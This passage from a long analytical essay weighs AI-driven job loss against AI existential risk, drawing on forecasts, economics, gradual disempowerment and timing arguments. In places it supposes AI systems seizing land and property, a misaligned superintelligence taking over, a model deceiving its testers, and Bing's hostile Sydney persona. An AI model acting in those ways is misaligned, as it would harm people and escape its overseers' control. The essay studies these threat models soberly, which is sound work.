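| Future people count, with a 0.1% extinction risk every century | 2.2 billion | 820 trillion | 0.0003% |

The fourth row matters most for the dispute. If full substitution went badly for everyone, extinction would have to be 30% likely to match it in expected harm, so the claim that extinction dwarfs unemployment holds much more clearly for partial displacement. The threshold also depends on how likely the job loss is. If the base case had only an even chance, its threshold would halve. The threshold is higher for a later extinction, because many people alive today would die of other causes first. An extinction twenty years from now would take little more than half as many years of life from people alive today as an immediate one, and the base-case threshold would rise to a little over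 1%.

#### Counting future people

The last two rows use a model that David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* takes from Toby Ord. Thorstad, a philosopher, assumes that each century of human life has the same value *v* and that the risk of extinction in each century is always *r*. The expected value of all later centuries is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand at 0.1%. Including the present century raises the total to *v*/*r*, or five and a thousand centuries' worth respectively. If the population stays at 8.2 billion, *v* is 820 billion years of life.

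Thorstad concludes that, however high this century's risk is, cutting it by a fraction *f* is worth only *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. So even removing the risk completely is worth no more than one extra century, and halving it from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. A project that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good. People who think humanity faces great danger in every century should therefore expect a short future and value it less. They can avoid this only by supposing that the danger will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and considers it poorly supported.

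His model weakens the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than anything else. But it does little to make job loss comparable to extinction, since one century of human life is still about 380 times the loss in the base case. For someone who accepts a 20% risk in every century, counting future people lowers the threshold only about twelvefold, from 0.7% to 0.05%.

#### Whether the probabilities are good enough

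In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which forecasters tried to persuade one another about such risks. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The 0.7% threshold lies between these figures. Ignoring any delay, the expected loss from extinction is between four and five times the base-case loss from unemployment at the experts' figure, and a little over half of it at the superforecasters' figure.

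The tournament's experts and superforecasters were also split on a lesser catastrophe, AI killing at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives median estimates of 12% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. If exactly a tenth died, the break-even probability would be about 6.6%. The article describes even the lowest estimates of extinction as worryingly high, which is reasonable if the alternative is to ignore the risk. But it doesn't follow that extinction, at a low probability, is a bigger problem than every severe economic one.

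The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability of AI extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a comparable set of past events nor a reliable theory, so their figures are guesses. A good record on other questions cannot show whose guess is best. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government needs reasons it can explain before it limits people's freedom.

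In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can justify 3%, nobody can justify a figure close to zero either. The dispute weakens the break-even calculation less than the forecasts, because the calculation gives only the probability of extinction needed to break even, so a government can't use it to determine whether extinction is that likely.

Thorstad objects more broadly to resting large conclusions on small probabilities. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to establish high stakes in expectation. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and replies that people must give an argument for the 1%. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols.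 He would give that future a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most strong claims about the distant future must be very improbable, since they contradict one another.

Yetter-Chappell answered that he had been explaining how expected value works and that his figures were illustrative. He said the time of perils was far more credible than the time of carols, and that Thorstad had earlier called the case for it merely inconclusive, which wasn't enough to dismiss it. They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the probability is negligible.

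Thorstad's objection is weaker against the 0.7% threshold than against the lower ones. People insure against many risks of similar probability, and a claim that AI could cause extinction within decades can at least be investigated. The threshold in the last row of the table is about one in 380,000. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring probabilities of around one in 100,000 and Émile Borel around one in a million, so Condorcet would have ignored this probability but Borel would not. The more the case for separation relies on future people, the more it depends on how to treat tiny probabilities.

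#### Moral views that count fewer people

Some people think morality concerns only those who already exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create future people wrongs nobody. On this view the last two rows of the table no longer apply, but the base case still does, because it counts only people alive today.

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today, for the sake of analysis, and reaches a result that should trouble anyone who bases the case for separation on lost years of life. He supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would bring medicine that keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise the average person's expected remaining life as long as the chance of immediate extinction was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly the 40 years that person has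 left now. If the gain were only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%. Counting only people alive today therefore makes extinction a greater loss than unemployment, but it can also make a high risk of extinction worth taking. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, and his answer depends on medicine that doesn't yet exist.

Other moral views give more weight to particular duties than to totals. A government may owe its own displaced workers support because it promised them a safety net or encouraged the technology that replaced them. Thorstad discusses an argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that such duties give way when the stakes are high enough, provided that no serious moral constraint forbids the action. He points out that the argument requires the stakes to be much higher. If the probability of extinction is about 0.7%, the expected losses from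 extinction and job loss are roughly equal, and the duty to the workers would still hold. At 10%, the expected loss from extinction would be about 15 times as large, and the case for overriding the duty would be stronger.

#### Scale and cause

Even if the argument from scale succeeds, it doesn't show that the two risks have different causes, since one cause can lead to harms of very different severity. AISafety.info's original explanation, for example, ranks extinction as worse than unemployment but attributes both to a single superintelligence. That ranking is a good reason to work on preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that the two risks are unrelated.

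The site's later version, *What about technological unemployment from AI?*, no longer ranks the two risks. It treats unemployment as a harm with its own possible remedy, windfall clauses, under which AI companies would promise to share extremely large profits.

### Different remedies

People who want to keep the two risks apart also argue that the same people and tools can't deal with both. One reader of the forum post *labor participation is an alignment risk* objected that falling employment might be a technical problem in economics but wasn't one in AI, and was "unrelated to the skill set of AI people". The author replied that linking related ideas isn't necessarily bad, and asked for objections to the post's claims instead of its structure.

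Job loss and existential risk mostly require different kinds of work. Finding out why a model deceives its testers takes different expertise from designing a wage subsidy or unemployment insurance. In 2013, Yudkowsky's proposed remedies for joblessness included steadier growth in total spending, lower taxes on the poorest workers and fewer barriers to entering a trade, none of which would make a superintelligence safer.

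However, different causes don't always call for different remedies. Yudkowsky himself observed that a remedy need not address a problem's cause. If labour regulation had caused Europe's unemployment, better monetary policy might still have cured most of it. By the same logic, slowing the development of advanced AI could help with both risks, whatever their causes.

### What could go wrong with a single framework

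Eldred's main complaint was that lumping the risks together leaves people afraid without knowing what they are afraid of, how afraid they should be or what they could do. He described an article in the online magazine *Quartz* about unemployment from automation that carried pictures from *I, Robot* and *Terminator 2*. He also described a public panel whose moderator asked whether AI might endanger humanity's existence. One panellist, Tom Kalil, mentioned AlphaGo and then moved on to automation and algorithmic bias without answering.

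His examples are convincing, but they are examples of careless discussion. A single list with separate headings for job loss and extinction, giving a cause and a probability for each, would have answered all three of his questions. An editor could still use a picture of a killer robot to illustrate a story about accountants, whatever scheme the experts used.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence list of reasons for banning superintelligence raises a related worry, that grouping the two risks makes people lose sight of their relative size. But comparing their size requires measuring both on the same scale, as the break-even calculation does by converting them into years of good life. If economists and safety researchers kept their subjects entirely apart, neither group would have a reason to make the comparison.

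A single framework could also lead people to apply a remedy to the wrong problem. Yudkowsky thought that blaming AI for the unemployment of 2013 drew attention away from central banks and labour laws. Conversely, a government might pay for retraining and tell voters that it had dealt with the dangers of AI, although it had done nothing about loss of control. But separating job loss from extinction doesn't guarantee the right remedy, because an official could still spend money on retraining people whom machines had fully replaced.

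The last worry is that failed predictions about jobs could make warnings about extinction less credible. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei predicted in spring 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about extinction, has also warned of mass unemployment. If unemployment is still near 5% in 2030, people who heard both warnings from the same speakers may dismiss the one about extinction.

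Whether listeners should doubt warnings about extinction after a forecast of mass job loss fails depends on why it failed. If employment held up because AI stopped improving, the forecast of dangerous superintelligence would deserve less confidence too. If AI kept improving but employers were slow to adopt it, or new jobs appeared as quickly as old ones disappeared, the failed forecast would be little evidence about the risk of extinction. Separate frameworks would help listeners draw this distinction, but they would not protect the credibility of a speaker who had based both forecasts on the same claim about how fast AI is advancing.

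## The case for treating the two together

Amodei's list and the Statement on Superintelligence both name job loss beside extinction, which does not require claiming that one leads to the other. Some writers do make that claim, arguing that states, firms and armies treat people tolerably well largely because they need them, and that replacing people entirely with machines would end that need. People could then lose their influence for good, and perhaps their lives, even if no machine ever disobeyed an order. Partial displacement matters to this argument mainly as a step toward full replacement, because workers who can find other paid work are still useful to somebody.

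### Why usefulness protects people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they work badly unless people are alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

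A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey, since the soldiers come from the same population as the crowd. Even a dictator needs people to guard prisons and collect taxes. Machines that followed every order would remove that constraint.

Governments' reliance on human labour has often failed to protect people from having their property seized, losing their rights or being killed in genocides. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such systems still left people some influence, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This is weak protection, since millions can die before a regime collapses, but they argue that people would lose even that if the economy and the army could run without them.

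### Gradual disempowerment in the economy

Today's economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it because she earns money from her own work. If AI systems did all this work, customers would no longer earn wages, and firms would have less reason to make what those customers want.

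Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace people with AI even if no manager wants this outcome, for several reasons. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to a rival that lets faster systems decide. Firms can also copy an AI system instead of training new staff. Employing people brings taxes, safety rules and minimum wages, few of which apply to machines. Finally, once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer students train for it and fewer firms pay for training, which makes the replacement more likely even if the expectation was premature.

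The milder possible result is what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable through dividends or state payments, but their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing. If output grew a hundredfold while human income tripled, the human share of income would fall to 3% of its starting level. Most economic activity might then serve purposes unrelated to people. The harsher possibility is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. They might be unable to afford food and housing even though entertainment is almost free. This could happen because AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on.

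In a simplified model that the paper adapts from economic simulations, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. The model only illustrates a possibility, but it suggests that a decade of rising pay would be weak evidence against the argument.

### Gradual disempowerment in culture

The paper treats culture as a set of ideas, practices and works of art that spread from person to person. Useful practices such as recipes and crafts tended to spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but one that destroyed its followers would eventually die out. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, a harmful ideology could survive without human believers.

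The paper's main example of a pattern that spreads through machines is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the actual harm was small. Sydney also became famous because users found it fascinating, so it is better evidence that machines can preserve a cultural pattern than that culture can continue without people.

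Job loss plays the smallest part here. People may turn to AI tutors, therapists and romantic partners because these are cheap, patient and always available, whether or not anybody has lost a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real conversations with language models, similarly argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work expresses different values from that of people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

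### Gradual disempowerment in the state

States have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the bureaucracy. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public education and political rights. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in schooling as autocracies and became democracies about two generations later.

AI could supply all three things that states need. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace many police and soldiers, and software could draft, interpret and apply the law. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to explain laws, and citizens would find it harder to object to rules they couldn't follow. In the worst case, the state would come to treat human involvement as an inefficiency or a security risk.

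Many governments pay pensions for decades to people who will never work again, which is a counterexample to the idea that states care only for people whose labour they need. But pensioners have votes, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. If almost nobody worked, people would still have votes, but there would be few workers with that reason to support them.

### How the three reinforce one another

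The state can restrain the economy, and voters and public opinion can restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues think these connections can equally well spread harm from one system to another, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise spend the profits of automation on lobbying for looser rules, while displaced workers would have less money to support unions and political parties. The next round of automation would then meet less resistance.

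Remedies for job loss can also replace one problem with another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the loss of wages. But citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it for money and safety, and because the government would need little from them, it would have less reason to serve them.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies resist regulation to protect their profits, governments compete to build AI before their rivals do, and individuals adopt whatever is convenient. Because these choices drive the process, making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't prevent it. Obedient systems could still together leave people without influence. For those who treat the two risks together, this is the best answer to the claim that full substitution differs from loss of control because only loss of control requires disobedient machines.

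Kulveit and colleagues think that the last step of the argument, from lost influence to human extinction or something similar, is plausible because the loss would be worldwide and permanent, and people need a lot of land and energy to live well. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whose work they survey, puts the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AGI at 50%, with pollution, resource depletion and war among the possible causes. That figure is a personal judgement, open to the same objections as other estimates of extinction. The earlier steps, from lost work to lost influence, have a good deal of support in economics and political history, but the step to extinction has much less.

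### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues more narrowly that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people either for the taxes or profits they generate, or because people can threaten the organisations' hold on power through votes or revolt. If AI fully replaced human workers, that would directly remove the financial reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but governments would have less reason to fund schools if educated workers brought in no revenue.

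Their evidence comes from states that live on income from oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens' work. These states tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than comparable countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

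The pattern has large exceptions. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two countries, both ruled by autocrats who had been in power since the 1970s, that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the text that AI systems process, also compares AI with oil but overlooks this difference. It includes Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths.

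Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers believe they face. A ruler who fears revolt may buy support with hospitals and schools, while one who doesn't can keep the money. If this explanation is right, Oman is less reassuring than it looks, because a government with automated police and surveillance might have no revolt to fear.

Norway is a better reason for hope. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that countries could survive the arrival of AI wealth if they already had good institutions.

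AI differs from oil in ways that mostly strengthen the argument. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop their people's skills for later, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Neither would be true of a state that ran on highly capable AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approached the oil shares, the curse would be taking hold.

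At best, they expect something like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without inherited capital can change much. At worst, they expect the pursuit of AI power to slowly drive humanity to extinction. The first outcome would be disappointing, but few people would call it an existential catastrophe.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Writers on an internet forum debated whether unemployment itself is the danger. The opening post observed that ordinary people fear AI because of their jobs, while most regular writers there worried more about machines killing everyone. It argued that ordinary people had the better instinct. Society, it said, encourages people to thrive as professionals because professionals produce what everyone lives on, and technological unemployment, meaning the full replacement of human workers, would remove that reason. As long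 as people were competitive at most tasks, AI systems would have reason to trade with them, or even enslave them, instead of killing them or letting them starve.

One reader replied that the post conflated whether people can compete with machines, whether they have work, and whether humanity survives. People who are worse than machines at every task can still trade with them because of comparative advantage.

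Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 5 meals. The machine is better at both. But cooking 5 meals would take it six minutes, in which it could write 10 reports. The person would take an hour to cook them, and could write only 1 report in that time. If there is only one machine, its owner therefore gains by having it write while the person cooks, and would trade up to 10 reports for an hour of the person's cooking.

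This happy result depends on the machine's time being scarce. Now suppose that the owner can run as many copies as he likes, at a cost of *c* per copy per hour. One copy cooks 50 meals, so the labour in a meal costs *c*/50. Nobody will pay a person more than that for cooking a meal, and at 5 meals an hour the person can earn at most

5 × *c*/50 = *c*/10 an hour.

Writing reports pays even less, at most *c*/100, so cooking is still the person's best job. The table shows what the person would earn in a ten-hour day.

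| Cost of running one AI copy for an hour | Most a person can earn in an hour | Most a person can earn in a ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $100 |
| $10 | $1 | $10 |
| $5 | $0.50 | $5 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $1 |

Work never disappears in this example, however cheap the machines become. But the wage falls in proportion to the machines' running costs, and the theory of comparative advantage does not guarantee that it stays above what a person needs to live.

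Cheap machines would also make meals cheaper. If labour were the only cost of a meal, an hour's wage would always buy 5 meals, and nobody who worked would go hungry. But food also requires land, water and energy, and people need somewhere to live. If land, water, energy and housing cost $5 a day, perhaps because AI companies were bidding for the same land and power, a person working ten hours a day would fall below subsistence once a copy cost less than $5 an hour to run. Barnett's model of falling wages also depends on scarce land and energy. In a passage that Drago and Laine quote, Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

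People who own land or capital can escape this trap. A family whose land earns $5 a day for each member can live without wages, and competition for land would raise the family's rental income along with its expenses. The reader who defended comparative advantage argued that people with land could always use cheap machines to produce what they needed. Another participant answered that the poorest 55% of the world's people own only about 1% of its capital. This largely settles the economic question, because comparative advantage guarantees people work but not a living wage, and only people with enough property can live without one.

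#### Whether AI systems would respect property

According to the reader who defended comparative advantage, the existential danger is that very capable AI systems would stop respecting property rights. Trade would continue for as long as they respected those rights, but taking land is much easier than buying it from billions of reluctant owners, and large projects are easier for a builder who doesn't have to keep the Earth habitable. If AI systems did stop respecting property rights, people would lose everything through something more like a war than a recession, and it would be wrong to call that unemployment.

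The distinction is sound. The cook on ten cents an hour is uncompetitive but employed, while a retired person with a good pension is fine without a job. A misaligned superintelligence could kill people even if everyone had a job.

But other participants pointed out that somebody has to enforce property rights. Governments recruit their own citizens as police and soldiers, and if AI systems took over that work, people's property would be only as safe as those systems were reliable. Whether people could compete with AI systems for that work would then matter to their survival after all. One participant questioned whether AI systems would steal, since developers who could make them respect property could probably also make them obey laws against killing and laws that provide for the poor.

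Lawful trade could also leave people powerless. Owners might hand assets to AI managers one at a time, because the machines used them better, and then have little chance of getting them back. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that capital doesn't preserve power when growth is fast. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Landowners did not starve, though, so the example is evidence of relative disempowerment but not of absolute disempowerment.

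### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects job loss with extinction without assuming that people become useless. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster, as in Bostrom's paper-clip story. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms build up and weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change builds up in a comparable way, through emissions that are individually trivial.

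She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, few new ones have appeared, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. AI has also spread false information, made cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and extended surveillance. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and governments that can't cooperate drift into wars.

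Job loss is a risk factor in this scenario. It falls short of full substitution, since most people could still be working, but it goes beyond the partial displacement economists have usually known, because the people who lose their jobs mostly don't find others. The scenario supports taking a severe jobs crisis seriously as a danger to civilisation, but gives no reason to think that job loss alone would be enough. Without the cyberattack, the false information or the surveillance, the outcome might be only a bad decade.

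One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread but a much weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since the world recovered economically from the pandemic. For job loss to count as a cause of existential catastrophe on this route, someone would have to show why survivors could not rebuild.

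She also argues against studying social and existential risks in isolation, because harms that specialists monitor separately can combine unnoticed. Her conclusion is easier to accept than her scenario, since a researcher only has to think such harms could combine.

### What the argument needs

The strongest arguments for treating job loss and existential risk together, from disempowerment and the intelligence curse, depend on machines replacing nearly all human labour. If machines did 90% of tasks but people remained essential for the rest, workers could still strike, pay taxes and refuse orders. The rest would probably include much physical work for a while. Drago and Laine think that capable robots are further off than AGI, while *Embodied AI* (2025) suggests that robots controlled by AGI could eventually automate all physical labour and make employers less responsive to workers' needs.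 Until then, builders and nurses would keep some bargaining power, though perhaps less each year as displaced office workers sought the same jobs. Employment statistics so far show nothing close to replacement of nearly all labour.

Mass destitution would happen only if redistribution were weak, but the milder loss of influence could happen even if it were strong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports models in which the economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30–40% of economically valuable tasks. Sharing a small part of that growth would keep everyone comfortable, as Bostrom and his co-authors calculated for a much richer world. Drago and Laine doubt that the sharing would happen. They cite a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemic. They also expect countries to fear that taxing their AI companies heavily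 would put them behind their rivals. *Position* concludes that governments should pass the necessary taxes early, while they still have a reason to.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes attaching AI agents to corporations so that courts can hold somebody liable, takes a more hopeful view. It answers the worry about disempowerment by observing that the returns from automation must go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But the returns could go to a handful of shareholders. The right to vote is a better answer, though Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep that right and achieve less with it, so pointing to it doesn't refute them.

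The argument also depends on the loss of influence being irreversible. If a population lost its influence for fifty years and then won it back, it would have suffered terribly, but the loss would not have been an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could be permanent because AI surveillance and policing could stop protests before they became a threat. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that slows it, such as people organising against a technology that harms them. In his view, both accounts describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has little precedent.

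His criticism of what both accounts emphasize is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protest and revolution, mainly to explain why these would stop working. Much depends on timing, since a strike that could force a government to act in the early years of automation might achieve nothing twenty years later. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious conflict of its own, perhaps before the technology arrives. So his argument is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power gradually and quietly, but not that the future is safe.

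### Whether job loss causes the danger

The claim that job loss makes an existential catastrophe more likely is easy to confuse with the claim that both follow from the same AI capability, so that they tend to arrive together although neither causes the other. Grace's argument that AI agents more capable than people could produce both outcomes supports only the second claim. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the first claim, with a flowchart in which AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs.

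We can tell the claims apart by asking what would happen to the danger if a law kept everyone in a paid job while AI kept improving. If job loss caused the danger, the law would reduce it. The answers below are illustrative and differ by route.

| Route to catastrophe | Role of job loss | Would the law help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse | Partly a cause, through lost wages and taxes; partly a sign that nobody needs people's work | A little, while the law lasted |
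| Accumulative collapse | One cause among several | Probably |
| Takeover by a misaligned superintelligence | None needed | No |

A woman whose only job is to approve decisions that an AI system has already made better than she could would still earn a wage, so she could buy things and pay taxes. She could also stop the company by refusing to sign, but only because the law requires her signature, and the company would have good reason to lobby against that law. Earlier workers had protection because their employers could not manage without them. Unemployment would be a symptom of losing that protection, and a government could address unemployment without restoring the protection.

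This case for treating the two risks together differs somewhat from the one supporters often make. The dangerous change is that people become unnecessary, and mass unemployment is the most visible result. People could become unnecessary before they lost their jobs, if firms kept staff on out of habit or to avoid bad publicity.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the real danger may be capitalism. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". A country that shared ownership of the machines widely could avoid destitution. But a government that owned every machine on its citizens' behalf would need their labour no more than a private company would, and citizens would have to rely on its goodwill or on their power to replace it.

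## Which would come first, mass unemployment or existential danger?

Lists that sort AI risks by date almost always put job loss before extinction. Kurbalija did so in 2023, and in 2017 Eldred dated them decades apart. That order fits what has happened so far, since employers already use software to do paid work and no AI system has brought humanity near extinction. It looks less obvious if we compare when AI could cause lasting mass unemployment with when it could make an existential catastrophe possible.

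### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* that AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity could arrive soon after the kind that causes lasting unemployment, or even before it. He begins with trucking. If AI took it over, more than 3 million Americans would lose their jobs, but he expects them to find others, as displaced workers have for centuries. By his figures, US unemployment was 5% to 6%, about the same as fifty years earlier.

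To keep those drivers out of work permanently, he reasons, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every task that anyone will pay for. He can think of many jobs that would be hard to take from them. Some people want a human to care for them. Other jobs need deft hands, and he thinks robots are improving more slowly than software. People could also supply training data where AI struggles, interview their neighbours for surveys, or work on the small farms that richer customers like to buy from. Such jobs might even pay well, because automation elsewhere would make society richer.

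For low-skilled workers to find no work, AI and robots would have to match perhaps 10% of people at everything they can do, including conversation, reasoning and fine handwork. Karnofsky asks how far that is from a world with PASTA, his term for AI that can do everything successful scientists and engineers do, and so could automate science and technology. He sees a "solid chance" that PASTA will come first, because it might not need much dexterity or social skill. It could then bring a productivity explosion, and possibly human extinction, before anyone was totally unemployable. He suspects that people who expect decades between mass unemployment and existential danger are assuming that whatever is easy for humans will be easy for AI.

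The argument is about AI fully replacing workers, or at least a large group of them. It agrees with the lists in placing partial displacement near the present. The argument fails if mass unemployment can happen with much less versatile AI, or if automating science turns out to require just as much versatility as replacing those workers.

### How much AI would mass unemployment take?

Karnofsky's first claim assumes that displaced workers' pay can fall until somebody hires them, and often it can't. Suppose the best job left to a former driver is worth $9 an hour to an employer, and the legal minimum wage is $12. No employer can lawfully hire him at a profit, even though no machine can do the job. He might also turn the job down if benefits or an early pension were worth more to him. To leave him unemployed, AI would then only have to beat him at tasks worth more than $12 an hour, which is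 much easier than beating him at nearly everything. A government could remove the obstacle by subsidising his wages, but it would have to act in time.

Workers also can't always move to where the jobs are. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) describes a working paper by the economists Doug Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, who compare AI with the surge of cheap Chinese exports in the early 2000s. That surge eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007 and devastated manufacturing towns, although there was plenty of work elsewhere in the country. In their AI scenario, about 3 million people, or 2% of the labour force, are out of work at any given time. Elmendorf thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades but expects most of the people affected to find new work, which is close to Karnofsky's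 view.

One of Karnofsky's refuges for displaced workers, jobs training AI systems, looks small. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, the economist rejects the idea that these jobs could absorb displaced workers, because few people hold them compared with the number whose work AI could replace.

Karnofsky sets temporary displacement aside because he sees no reason to think it would differ importantly from normal job turnover. This is the weakest step in his argument, because unemployment can be temporary for each person and still add up to mass unemployment. The number of people out of work at any moment is the number who lose jobs each year multiplied by the average time, in years, they take to find another. The US labour force is about 170.5 million, so raising unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10.2 million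 more people out of work. The table shows how many people AI would have to displace each year, on top of normal turnover, to cause that rise.

| Average time before finding new work | Extra workers displaced each year | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 20.5 million | 12% |
| One year | 10.2 million | 6% |
| Two years | 5.1 million | 3% |

None of these workers would be unemployable, but there could be many of them. NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US* reports a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that AI could force 11 million US workers into new careers by 2035. That is roughly 1.2 million a year, and if each took a year to find work, unemployment would rise by about 0.7 of a percentage point. Acemoglu's worst case, a tripling of US unemployment within a decade, would require much faster job displacement. He thinks the speed of change is new, since the first phase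 of the Industrial Revolution took 80 years and AI is changing many sectors within one or two years.

New jobs may also lag behind the losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which tries to explain why job losses appear before job creation, follows successive cohorts of new US firms in Census records from 1978. The cohorts kept about 80% of their initial employment. New firms can evidently supply lasting jobs, but someone has to found them first, and workers who lose their jobs this year can't wait long.

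AI that can't do everything could therefore still cause mass unemployment if it displaced part of the workforce fast enough. Karnofsky's claim holds for unemployment that lasts no matter how long people have to adjust.

### Does automating science take less?

Some sciences suit Karnofsky's second claim better than others. Biologists have to grow cells and physicists have to build apparatus, so an AI system without good robots would have to hire people for this work. AI research mostly consists of writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results, so it requires little physical work. AI might therefore automate its own improvement well before it automates plumbing. Better systems could then design better robots, though factories would still need time to make them.

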